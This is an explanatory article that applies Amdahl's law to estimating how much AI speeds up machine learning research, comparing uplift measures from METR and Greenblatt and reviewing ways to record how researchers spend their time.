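# Estimating research speedup with Amdahl's law from how AI researchers spend their time

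## Amdahl's law and the work of a machine learning researcher

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a whole process becomes when only some of its parts get faster. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, made the argument behind it in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer speeds it up less than one might hope. The same arithmetic applies to machine learning research, the work of designing, training and testing AI models, now that AI systems do a good deal of it. Researchers write code, debug it, wait for experiments, study results, read, and talk to colleagues. AI speeds up these activities by very different amounts.

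So a researcher can get code written many times faster without finishing the project many times sooner. *When AI builds itself* (2026), an article from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged in 2021–2025. Progress in what the models can do has sped up far less. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an outside evaluation by METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. The two figures measure different things, and lines of code are a crude measure of work done. But OpenAI also expects a gap of this kind. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers contribute code faster and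 run more experiments, but that overall progress will probably not speed up as much, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### One project from idea to result

Suppose a researcher wants to reduce the computation a language model needs to process long documents. Usually, a mechanism called attention compares each word with every word before it, so the computation grows steeply with the length of the text. Sparse attention compares each word with only some of the others. The researcher tests whether a given model performs as well with sparse attention. This is ordinary work. One of the eight researchers interviewed for Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) recalled spending at least a month on variants of sparse attention.

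The researcher first reads papers and code from earlier work on sparse attention to learn which selections worked and in how large a model. There are also meetings early on, because a colleague may know of a failed attempt that nobody wrote up, and somebody has to agree that the idea deserves time on the company's computers.

Coding means changing an existing program, often a very large one, to implement the idea. The researcher rewrites the attention step, adds settings so that the old and new versions can run side by side, and writes the evaluations, which are tests that will measure the model's quality.

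When the program fails, the researcher has to debug it. Some faults stop the program and produce an error message, which gives the researcher a place to look. One of Owen's participants described the harder case, where the program reports no error but its results are mathematically wrong. The researcher then has to work back from the wrong results to the line that caused them.

To launch a run, the researcher picks the data, the model size and the number of processors, claims those processors on a shared cluster and starts the training program. The run may take minutes or weeks. The researcher spends much of this stage waiting, but also has to monitor the run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, has a separate group for monitoring, which covers watching runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and fixing runs that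 go wrong. Faster thinking does little to shorten the wait. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine a 900-fold increase in thinking labor, and concluded that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck.

Analysis means interpreting the results. The researcher plots the new model's scores against the old one's, checks whether a small gap is real or due to random starting values, and looks at individual answers that changed. Often the result is unclear or points to a mistake in the set-up, and the researcher goes back to the code. Owen's participants described their work as a loop like this, from hypothesis to experiment to result and back to hypothesis. After enough rounds, the researcher writes up the results, and people meet to decide whether to build the change into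 the company's next large model.

### Amdahl's argument about parallel computers

Amdahl (1967) disagreed with computer designers who had been saying for a decade that the single processor had reached its limits and that the way forward was to have many processors work on a problem together. He reported that about 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs went to what he called data management housekeeping, roughly the moving and arranging of data around the main calculation, and that this fraction had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential, meaning that its steps had to follow one another, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a special-purpose machine might cut housekeeping to half that level, but very probably not to a third.

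He concluded from this that parallel machines could run at most five to seven times faster than the sequential rate. If a job takes 100 minutes and 40 of them are housekeeping, halving the housekeeping leaves 20 minutes that no number of processors can shorten, so the job can run at most 100/20 = 5 times faster. Cutting the housekeeping to a third leaves 13.3 minutes, which gives a limit of 7.5. Amdahl noted that the limit would hold even if a separate processor did the housekeeping alongside the rest. The other 60 minutes of calculation would then need to run only three or four times faster to finish along with the housekeeping, and speeding them up further would not shorten the job. He wrote that effort put into parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed rises by very nearly as much.

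Amdahl expected real machines to achieve well below even a fivefold speedup. Physical problems have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, and he estimated that such complications would slow a parallel machine by another factor of roughly three to ten.

The 1967 paper contains no equations. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl* (2015), a memorial article, the formula was on Amdahl's slides, and he used it in a debate about the ILLIAC IV, a parallel computer then under development. Amdahl estimated that the operating system would take 25 to 45 percent of the machine's processor cycles, and argued that 64 processors would therefore make it only two to four times faster. Three years later, Willis Ware repeated the formula in a report for the RAND Corporation and called it "Amdahl's law". Amdahl did not publish his original version until his career memoir, Amdahl (2013).

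### The formula and its ceiling

Before AI help, a researcher spends a fraction *p* of working time on coding, called the time share of coding, and the remaining 1 − *p* on everything else. The task speedup, *s*, is the time coding takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, which includes writing the instructions, waiting for the answer and checking it. If an AI system finishes a ten-hour job in half an hour, but instructing it and checking its work take the researcher another hour and a half, the task speedup is 5, not 20.

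Set the original total time to 1. Coding used to take *p* and now takes *p*/*s*, while everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The overall speedup, *S*, is the old total divided by the new one:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Going from two activities to many takes one more step. Divide the working time into as many activities as the records allow, with time shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on that add up to 1, and give each its own task speedup. Every activity now takes its own *p*/*s*, and the new total is the sum of these:

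*S* = 1 / (*p*₁/*s*₁ + *p*₂/*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ/*s*ₙ) = 1 / Σ(*p*/*s*)

An activity that AI leaves as it was has *s* = 1, and one that AI slows down has an *s* below 1.

The unaccelerated share, *u*, is the sum of the time shares of all the activities that AI does not speed up. However fast the other activities become, the new total cannot fall below *u*, so *S* cannot rise above a ceiling of 1/*u*. Amdahl's figures of five and seven were ceilings. His figures of two and four for the ILLIAC IV were roughly ceilings too, since 1/0.45 is 2.2 and 1/0.25 is 4.

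Here is the calculation for a ten-week project in which coding takes half the time and AI speeds up nothing else.

| Task speedup for coding | Weeks of coding | Weeks of everything else | Total weeks | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 5 | 5.6 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 5.05 | 1.98 |
| Without limit | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

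A fivefold speedup in coding saves four weeks by cutting it from five weeks to one. Any further speedup, even to instant coding, can save only one more week. The researcher could also save that week by doing all the other work 25% faster, in four weeks instead of five.

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup as a harmonic average of the task speedups (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals), in which low values weigh most. If half the time has a speedup of 5 and the other half has a speedup of 1, the ordinary average is 3. That is far too high, because the slow half still takes as much calendar time as before, while the fast half shrinks to a fifth.

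The formula also requires time shares recorded before the tools arrived. Once coding is five times faster, it takes up only one sixth of the researcher's time, or 17 percent. Using 17 percent as *p* would give an overall speedup of 1.15, when the true figure is 1.67. If the shares were recorded after the tools arrived, the overall speedup is the sum of each share multiplied by its task speedup, which here is (1/6 × 5) + (5/6 × 1) = 1.67. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

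### What the formula assumes about research

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI agents. Decisions that are new to the agent, and so need human judgment, take the place of Amdahl's sequential instructions. Liang grants that the law is "ultimately just algebra" on a definition. The algebra is sound enough, but the assumptions about work that come with it from computing can be wrong.

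Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of work, so the sparse-attention project needs the same code, runs and analysis with AI as without. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected to this assumption in computing. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had three applications in which the sequential part took between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the time. On their machine of 1,024 processors, Amdahl's law limits such programs to a speedup of roughly 110 to 200, but they reported more than 1,000 for all three. The speedups were higher because people with a bigger machine give it a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, and the sequential part hardly grows. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and asked how much more work got done. His formula is the backwards calculation above, with shares measured on the parallel machine. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing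 Amdahl's Law*, shows that it also fits Amdahl's own form if the parallel share can rise with the size of the machine, so the disagreement was only about whether the split is fixed.

Research projects grow in this way too. A researcher who had time for three variants of sparse attention now tries twelve, and learns more in the same time. Projects can also grow through unwanted work. If AI-written code has more hidden faults, debugging will take longer than its old time share allows for. In the survey of more than 600 scientists in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), respondents reported substantial demand for checking AI output and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

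The formula also adds times together, which is right only if people do one activity after another. Suppose training runs go on in the background while the researcher writes code for later ones, and each activity takes five weeks. The project takes five weeks without AI. If AI makes coding five times faster, the project still takes five weeks because the runs do. The true speedup is 1, but the formula gives 1.67. The formula can also underestimate the speedup. If the researcher used to alternate between coding and waiting for runs, for ten weeks in all, and agents now write the code five times faster during the runs, the project shrinks to five weeks. That is a speedup of 2, which the formula would give only if coding took no time. This kind of overlap is now common. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, and a growing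 number of its researchers had four or more agents running at once.

Finally, the formula assumes that the work stays the same, as it does when a processor runs a given program, but researchers can change what they choose to do. A researcher who finds that experiments have become quick to code may well run more of them, and perhaps think less about which ones are worth running. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time into more research. When people shift their mix of work toward tasks that have become faster, the gain in useful output can differ from *S*. Some of Anthropic's eightfold rise in code probably comes from such a shift.

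## Choosing which speedup to calculate

If a laboratory reports that AI has made its researchers twice as productive, it could mean that they now finish their old work in half the time, that the work they do today would take twice as long without AI, or that their output is worth twice as much. One can be true without the others. The choice has to come before any arithmetic, because it determines which work to list and whether to record time shares from before or after the tools arrived.

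Anthropic published an ambiguous figure of this kind in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had asked technical staff how much "productivity uplift" they got from the model compared with no AI help. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. The company cautioned that uplift on individual tasks does not translate one-for-one into faster research, but the card did not give the wording of the question. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that outsiders could not tell what the 4 measured. His *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes four things it might have meant.

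### Greenblatt's four notions of uplift

Serial labor acceleration is the factor X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having everyone work X times faster without it. The extra speed applies to everything people do, including meetings, thinking and writing. At X = 4, each employee would do four hours of work in every hour, without burning out. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calls this quantity "researcher uplift".

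Parallel labor acceleration is the same comparison with headcount instead of speed. The company gives up its AI and becomes X times larger, with new staff who have the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company as the current staff.

Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Greenblatt's remaining notion, the fraction of work done by AIs, is a share rather than a multiplier. One example is the percentage of lines of code that AI wrote.

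These measures can differ within a single laboratory. Suppose its researchers used to split a 40-hour week evenly between coding and everything else. AI now makes coding four times faster, writes 90 percent of the lines of code, and speeds up nothing else. The researchers still code for 20 hours a week, so they produce four times as much code as before and the same amount of everything else.

Without AI, this week's code would take 80 hours and the other work 20. Researchers did those 100 hours of work in 40, so the current work acceleration is 100/40 = 2.5. Four times the code yields less than four times the research, because there are no more ideas or analyses than before. Suppose the laboratory's leaders judge that the week's output is worth two weeks of output before AI. Researchers without AI would have to work twice as fast at everything to match it, so researcher uplift is 2.

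Matching a doubling of speed by adding staff would take more than twice as many people, because some steps have to follow one another and a larger group spends more time coordinating. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland guess at the size of this penalty for a thought experiment. They treat N times as many workers as N^0.7 times as much labor when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 people, and as only N^0.3 times as much when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. With an exponent of 0.7, the laboratory would need 2.7 times its staff to match a doubling of speed, and with 0.3 it would need ten times. If Anthropic's employees had meant that AI was worth four times as many colleagues, their researcher uplift would have been about 2.6 with an exponent of 0.7.

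People may not draw this distinction when they answer a survey. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked them about both versions. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected people to give a higher number of copies than months, because dividing work among people adds overhead, but the answers did not clearly show this.

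Researchers aren't necessarily ten times faster when AI writes 90 percent of their lines of code. A researcher who has a model write every function and then checks every line may finish no sooner than one who types the code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* says that nobody knows how to convert this fraction into a speedup for engineers. The fraction also depends on what one counts, such as whether to include scripts that are run once and thrown away. Redwood Research guessed that even at 90 percent, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026 is therefore good evidence that people work differently, but only weak evidence of how much faster they are.

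### METR's three measures

The laboratory's figures of 2 and 2.5 differ because its researchers changed their mix of work once coding took less time. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill analyzed this effect in a note that METR published in May 2026. They use "old tasks" for what a person would do in a typical day before AI was available, and "new tasks" for what the person does in a typical day knowing AI is an option, including tasks that don't involve AI.

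Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks took without AI divided by the time they take with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks, and is the same as Greenblatt's current work acceleration. Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI divided by the value of a day's work without it, when people can rearrange their time. Researcher uplift is uplift in value measured in time, as the number of old weeks that one present week is worth.

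In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests (sets of changes to a program, which colleagues review before adding them). Each takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests. METR supposes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests.

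| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 4 + 2 = 6 hours | +33% |
| Value of the day's work | √(4 × 4) = 4 | √(4 × 8) = 5.66 | +41% |
| Time for the new tasks (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 4 + 8 = 12 hours | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | +50% |

So the same engineer with the same tool is 33, 41 or 50 percent more productive.

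The value of the engineer's output rises by at least 33 percent, because the engineer could keep the old mix of work. The old tasks now take six hours, and spending the other two hours on the same mix would bring the day's output to 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests. That is a third more of each, worth 5.33. The engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests because that combination is worth more.

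The reason for the upper limit is similar. Without AI, the engineer would need 12 hours to produce the new tasks, four documents and eight pull requests at an hour each. Six of each would take the same time and be worth 6 instead of 5.66. To match 5.66, the engineer needs only 5.66 of each, which takes 11.3 hours. Dividing 11.3 by 8 gives 1.41, which is again the uplift in value.

The same ordering appears in economists' measures of the cost of living, and METR credits it to Konüs, who published it in 1924. When some prices fall, shoppers buy more of whatever has become cheaper. Savings calculated from their old basket leave out what they gain by switching, while savings calculated from their new basket overstate that gain, because they would not have bought that basket at the old prices.

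Uplift in value falls between the limits, at a point that depends on how well doing more of one kind of work makes up for doing less of the other. If every pull request needed its own document, the engineer would do 5.33 of each, and uplift in value would be 33 percent, the same as uplift on old tasks.

The gap between the limits widens as AI gets faster. In METR's other example, without AI a document takes an hour and a pull request takes five, while with AI each takes an hour. Under the same square-root rule, the engineer goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to 4 of each. The old day's tasks take 8 hours without AI and 4.8 with it, an uplift of 67 percent. The new day's tasks take 24 hours without AI and 8 with it, an uplift of 200 percent. Value rises from 1.79 to 4, or 124 percent.

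With the square-root rule and an even split of time, the speedup on old tasks is the harmonic mean of the two task speedups, the speedup in value is the geometric mean, and the speedup on new tasks is the arithmetic mean. The table extends METR's examples to faster tools.

| Task speedup for pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
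| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 4.47 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

The choice of measure makes little difference when the speedup is small, but at a speedup of 20 it matters more than any likely error in timing the work. The middle column is also accurate only if research follows the square-root rule, which nobody has established.

### When the ordering fails

The ordering holds for somebody who divides their time in the most valuable way and knows how much AI speeds up each task, but real people fall short of this. Suppose the engineer enjoys working with AI so much that they spend seven hours of the day on pull requests. They then produce one document and 14 pull requests, worth √14 = 3.74, compared with 4 for a day without AI. Uplift on old tasks is still 33 percent and uplift on new tasks has risen to 88 percent, but value has fallen by 6 percent. Kwa thinks this is a real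 possibility at AI companies, because writing code has become more fun, and notes that company policy also affects how people spend their time.

Some departures are sensible. A researcher may spend weeks on a tool that is slow today in order to be good with it next year, and that time will count as waste in a measure of present output. There is also no standard way to divide a working day into tasks, and different divisions can give different numbers. METR warns that such problems could even make uplift on new tasks lower than uplift on old tasks.

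The proof also requires that doing twice as much of every task produces twice as much value, which Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) assume in *Formal Uplift*. Research may well not work like that, since researchers tend to try the best ideas first. Suppose the value of the engineer's day is the fourth root of the product of documents and pull requests, instead of the square root. The best split of time is the same as before, but value now rises only from 2 to 2.38, or 19 percent, which is below the 33 percent speedup for old tasks.

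Another of Cunningham and Whitfill's definitions of uplift in value avoids this problem by comparing the time the engineer would need to reach a given level of value without AI and with it. In the fourth-root case this still gives 41 percent, because 11.3 hours without AI are worth the same as 8 hours with it. Greenblatt's serial labor acceleration also compares times, so diminishing returns to research effort don't lower it, though they matter a good deal for how much progress a given researcher uplift produces.

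### Cadillac tasks

People also take on some tasks only because AI has made them quick. METR calls such a task a "Cadillac task" if it adds little value. These tasks barely affect uplift on old tasks, since nobody did them before, but they can raise uplift on new tasks almost without limit.

*Formal Uplift* reports that one of its two authors began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. This reduced months of work to minutes. But the author had written essentially no personal software before, and *Formal Uplift* takes this as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the work they would have required. Kwa lists examples from METR's own research, where staff have made a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks and have redone a project's entire statistical methodology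 for one sanity check.

An example in METR's survey report shows how large the distortion can be. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The other 36 hours of work are unchanged. Without AI the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 156/40 = 3.9. If the academic uses time well, the website was worth at least the four hours of ordinary work that it displaced. It was also worth less than 120 hours of that work, or the academic would already have built it by hand. The uplift in value for that week is therefore between 1 and 3.9, and probably near 1.

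The survey answers fit this account. Three questions about value had median answers between 1.4 and 2, while the same people gave a median of 3 for speed, meaning how much longer the tasks would have taken without AI. METR was surprised that the gap was not larger. Cadillac tasks may be less common than its staff had assumed, or people may give much the same impression of AI's usefulness whatever the question. METR could check the answers against actual output only in a few extreme cases.

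METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys were thinking of their new tasks, which would make their answers too high as estimates of value. Estimates from records of AI use may also be too high. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times for seven staff members on the tasks they did with Claude Code, and treats these figures as a soft upper bound on true uplift.

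### The measure that Amdahl's law gives

Amdahl's law with time shares from before AI gives uplift on old tasks. The law compares the time for a fixed list of work at the old and new speeds, and here that list is the old tasks:

uplift on old tasks = 1 / Σ(*p*/*s*) = *S*

For the laboratory where coding took half the week and became four times faster, *S* is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6. The laboratory's researcher uplift was 2 and its current work acceleration was 2.5.

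If the time shares were recorded after the tools arrived, multiplying each share by its task speedup and adding the results gives uplift on new tasks, which equals *S* only if the work has stayed the same. The laboratory's researchers still code for half the week, so their sum is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, not 1.6. Someone who applies this method to researchers' current time shares will therefore get the higher number and may mistake it for *S*.

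The task speedups also have to come from the old tasks. METR's example is an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) of Claude's effect on productivity across the whole economy. They took a list of occupational tasks from before AI, found that people regularly used Claude for about 11 percent of them, weighted by wages, and estimated from chat transcripts that it cut the time by 80 percent, a speedup of 5. Allowing for some shift toward the faster work, they estimated a productivity gain of about 17 percent. Amdahl's law would give 10 percent with the same inputs. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, because people use Claude for the jobs it does well. A translator may finish a paragraph five times faster without getting the same speedup on the rest of the old workload. The same could happen with debugging if researchers give AI the bugs that produce a clear error message and handle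 those that produce none themselves.

Uplift in value is the better target for estimating how much AI adds to research. METR considers it closer than speed to what matters, an employee's contribution to progress in AI, but finds it harder for people to estimate. The main advantage of Amdahl's law is that it requires no judgment about what the extra code is worth. If researchers use their time well, and *p* and *s* both describe the old work, *S* is a lower bound on researcher uplift. A laboratory that also records its present time shares can calculate an upper bound. With a fivefold speedup on half the work and an even split of time afterwards, the bounds are 1.67 and 3. With a twentyfold speedup, they are 1.9 and 10.5, too far apart to be of much use without an estimate of what the additional work is worth.

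## Recording how researchers spend their time

The time shares in Amdahl's law have to cover all of a researcher's work and add up to 1, so leaving an hour unrecorded inflates the share of every other activity. Suppose a researcher works 50 hours a week, with 30 hours of coding and 20 of meetings and conversation, and AI speeds up only the coding. The unaccelerated share is 40 percent, which limits the overall speedup to 2.5 times. If a study records only 10 of the 20 hours of meetings and conversation, it will put the unaccelerated share at 25 percent and the limit at 4 times.

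### Whom to record, and when

An estimate for a whole company needs records from everyone whose work goes into its models, including the engineers who keep the computers running and the managers who choose projects. These people spend their time very differently. Among the eight researchers Owen interviewed, those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those involved in large training runs described running them as a significant challenge. Senior participants spent less time on engineering than junior ones, so a sample of junior researchers would make the estimated share of time spent coding too high.

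The stage of a project matters too, because reading comes early and analysis late. Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994), in *Understanding Software Development*, addressed both problems at a large telephone-software organization. They grouped developers by project type, project phase, experience and several personal characteristics, then picked people at random within the groups and followed them for a year. Their sample was only 13 people, which they acknowledged was probably too few for statistical validity. A study of AI researchers could follow more people for less time each if it spread the recording over the year.

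### Choosing the activities

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entry for computer researchers is too vague to use here. One task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly everything in the sparse-attention project. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks is more detailed. Its six categories follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, includes monitoring runs, maintaining large clusters, and keeping customer-facing models stable. Epoch AI compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and asks researchers to correct it.

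Epoch AI also rates how much it thinks current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request under supervision, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective.

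The list can't yet be used with Amdahl's law because it doesn't give the share of researchers' time that each task takes. Suppose AI fully automates 45 of 60 tasks and does nothing for the other 15. The maximum overall speedup is 4x if every task takes equally long, but 1.67x if those 15 tasks take up 60 percent of researchers' time. The ratings also don't measure how much AI speeds up each task, since a person who directs and checks every step of a task rated 3 may save a lot of time or almost none.

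Epoch AI's rule for dividing tasks is useful, though: it split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. Much the same rule suits Amdahl's law, which applies a single speedup to each whole activity. Suppose a researcher spends 30 percent of their time writing code and 20 percent tracking down faults that produce no error message, and AI makes writing code ten times faster but speeds up nothing else. If the two activities are recorded separately, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.03) = 1.37. If they are recorded together as "coding" and the tenfold speedup is applied to both, the result is 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.82, which is higher than the 1.43 the researcher would get if writing code took no time at all.

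People can divide their own time only so finely. Owen could not say how long researchers spend creating hypotheses, because this overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's work. Perry and colleagues' form had eleven phases of development, and most people can probably keep only a dozen or so categories apart from hour to hour. It makes sense to choose categories that separate the activities whose speedups are likely to differ most.

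### Asking people to remember

A recall survey is the cheapest way to record how researchers spend their time. In a 2026 survey, METR asked technical workers how they divided their working time among activities. *Time Warp* (2025), a study of software developers, asked about the past week instead of a single day, partly to reduce the effect of day-to-day variation.

Labor economists have tested how well people remember their total hours by comparing their answers with time diaries of the previous day. A diary has a short recall period, and its entries must add up to 24 hours. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) found that people overestimated their working week by 5 to 10 percent. But *Is the workweek really overestimated?* (Frazis and Stewart, 2014) showed that the main table behind this result was inconsistent. In one comparison, the average for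 men and women together did not lie between the men's average and the women's average, as it must.

When Frazis and Stewart redid the analysis, they found that people overstated the hours they "usually" work by 2.0 hours a week in one survey and 3.7 in another. When people were asked about their actual hours in a particular recent week, their answers were within an hour of the diaries on average. So a survey of researchers should ask about last week's hours rather than usual hours.

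Dividing those hours among activities seems to be harder. For *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019) had developers install a plugin that recorded what they did in their code editor. On average, the developers estimated that they spent 49 percent of their time on tests, but the plugin recorded 28 percent. If testing were the only activity that AI could not speed up, the maximum overall speedup would be 2.0 times using the estimate and 3.6 times using the records. Some of the gap may be due to how the data were collected rather than bad memory. Developers gave their estimates when they registered a project, so these were partly forecasts, and the plugin missed any tests they ran outside the editor.

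Averages can also hide large individual errors. Among users of one editor, IntelliJ, the average error was only about 2 percentage points, but individual estimates ranged from roughly 40 points too low to 50 points too high. A team's average share may therefore be usable even when individual answers aren't, but only if people don't tend to err in the same direction, as they did in the full sample.

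Asking people how AI has *changed* their use of time is probably riskier. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 developers who used AI, and 53 percent reported no change in how often they switched between tasks. They also had two years of editor logs from 800 other developers. In those logs, the monthly number of times a developer returned to the editor from another window rose by about 6 each month among AI users and fell by about 8 among non-users. The survey and the logs cover different people, so they don't prove that anyone misjudged their own habits, but they do suggest that such changes are easy to miss.

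Interviews help with drawing up the task categories, because in an hour Owen could learn which tasks a researcher thinks of as separate. But eight people recruited through publications, professional contacts and referrals can't give a reliable estimate of the share of time spent on each task. Owen named measuring that time as a natural next step.

### Diaries and random prompts

People keeping a diary write down each day's activities that same day. Perry and colleagues' form divided the day into hours, and developers entered a short code for each hour. Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta's *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement* (1994), the journal version of the study, reports that most developers spent only two or three minutes a day filling it in.

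To check the diaries, an observer followed seven developers for five full days each, noting activities at intervals as short as three minutes. One developer's diary had a single entry from 8:00 to 18:00, for high-level design. The observer made 13 entries for that day, and design took up only about five hours. The rest of the day included lunch, colleagues' questions, administration and a survey report, and the developer went home almost an hour earlier than the diary entry indicated.

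Perry and colleagues still judged the diaries accurate for their level of detail, which is fair for finding out which phase a project is in. The lost minutes matter more for Amdahl's law. The observer counted an average of 75 minutes a day of unplanned contact with colleagues, or 13 percent of a nine-and-a-half-hour day. About two thirds of these contacts lasted less than five minutes, too short for an hourly form. If AI does not shorten these conversations, they alone limit the overall speedup to 7.6, and this limit cannot be calculated from a diary that records the time as design.

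Random prompts catch more of the short events. When developers were at their terminals, Perry and colleagues' observer asked them at regular intervals, "What are you doing now?" A phone can ask the same question without an observer, preferably at random times, because fixed times might always coincide with the same daily meeting. If researchers are coding at 30 percent of the prompts, coding takes up about 30 percent of their time.

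The number of prompts needed follows from the usual formula for sampling error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is an activity's true share of time and *n* is the number of answers. For an activity with a true share of 10 percent, 100 answers give a standard error of 3 percentage points. The 95 percent range is then about 4 to 16 percent, so the ceiling it sets on overall speedup could be anywhere from about 6 to 25. With 900 answers, which 30 researchers could give in a week at six a day, the standard error is 1 point and the ceiling is between about 8 and 12. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because one person's answers in the same week resemble each other. People also ignore prompts when they are in meetings or concentrating hard, so the missing answers aren't random.

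### Letting software keep the record

Tracking software doesn't rely on people's memory or interrupt their work, but it records only what happens on the computer. Logs from a code editor alone cover even less. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers spent just 25 percent of their time in the editor. *Mind the Gap* (2020) recorded how long consenting engineers at Microsoft spent in every application, and combined these logs with a daily email that asked them to rate their own productivity. A time study could use a similar email to ask about time away from the computer.

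A record of which application was open doesn't show what a person was doing in it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 study of programmers working with and without AI, researchers watched screen recordings of 74 tasks and labeled the activities by hand. The labels included active coding, reading, prompting an AI system, waiting for it, reviewing its output, and periods with no activity on the screen.

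Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose having AI do this labeling continuously at AI companies. They nickname the metric "AI-powered Toggl", after a time-tracking program. It has eight categories for ordinary research:

- writing and debugging code
- designing experiments and forming hypotheses
- running and monitoring experiments
- analyzing results
- reading research papers
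- designing systems
- meetings and collaboration
- setting up infrastructure and tools

Three more categories cover directing AI coding assistants, reviewing what AI has produced, and debugging AI behavior or output. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the median and mean percentage of time spent on each category across all researchers, and to track both over time. They would consider a shift of hours from ordinary research to the AI categories strong evidence of automation.

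Only the means are suitable for Amdahl's law, because the shares of time must add up to 100 percent and medians may not. For example, if each of three researchers spends 80 percent of the week on a different activity and 10 percent on each of the other two, the median share of every activity is 10 percent, and the medians add up to 30 percent. The means are about 33 percent each and add up to 100 percent. Means also depend on the weighting: in Beller and colleagues' data, tests took 28 percent of the time when every project counted equally, but 11 percent when every recorded hour did. For a company's total labor, each hour should count equally, provided that the software covers everyone about equally well.

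The categories would also need some changes. They combine writing and debugging code, although AI may speed these up by very different amounts, and they don't include waiting. An hour spent reviewing AI output could belong to coding, analysis or reading, depending on what the AI produced. For task speedups, such an hour counts under the activity it served, so each hour needs two labels, one for that activity and one for whether the researcher was working with AI.

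Chan and colleagues list further limits. The software can't record how hard someone is thinking, or an idea that comes on a walk. Researchers who have different skills and work on different problems are difficult to compare, and the share of time spent on each activity can change because a company's priorities have changed. Time spent is also an imperfect measure of the quality or amount of output. Employees may object to the tracking, and a detailed breakdown could reveal the company's strategy.

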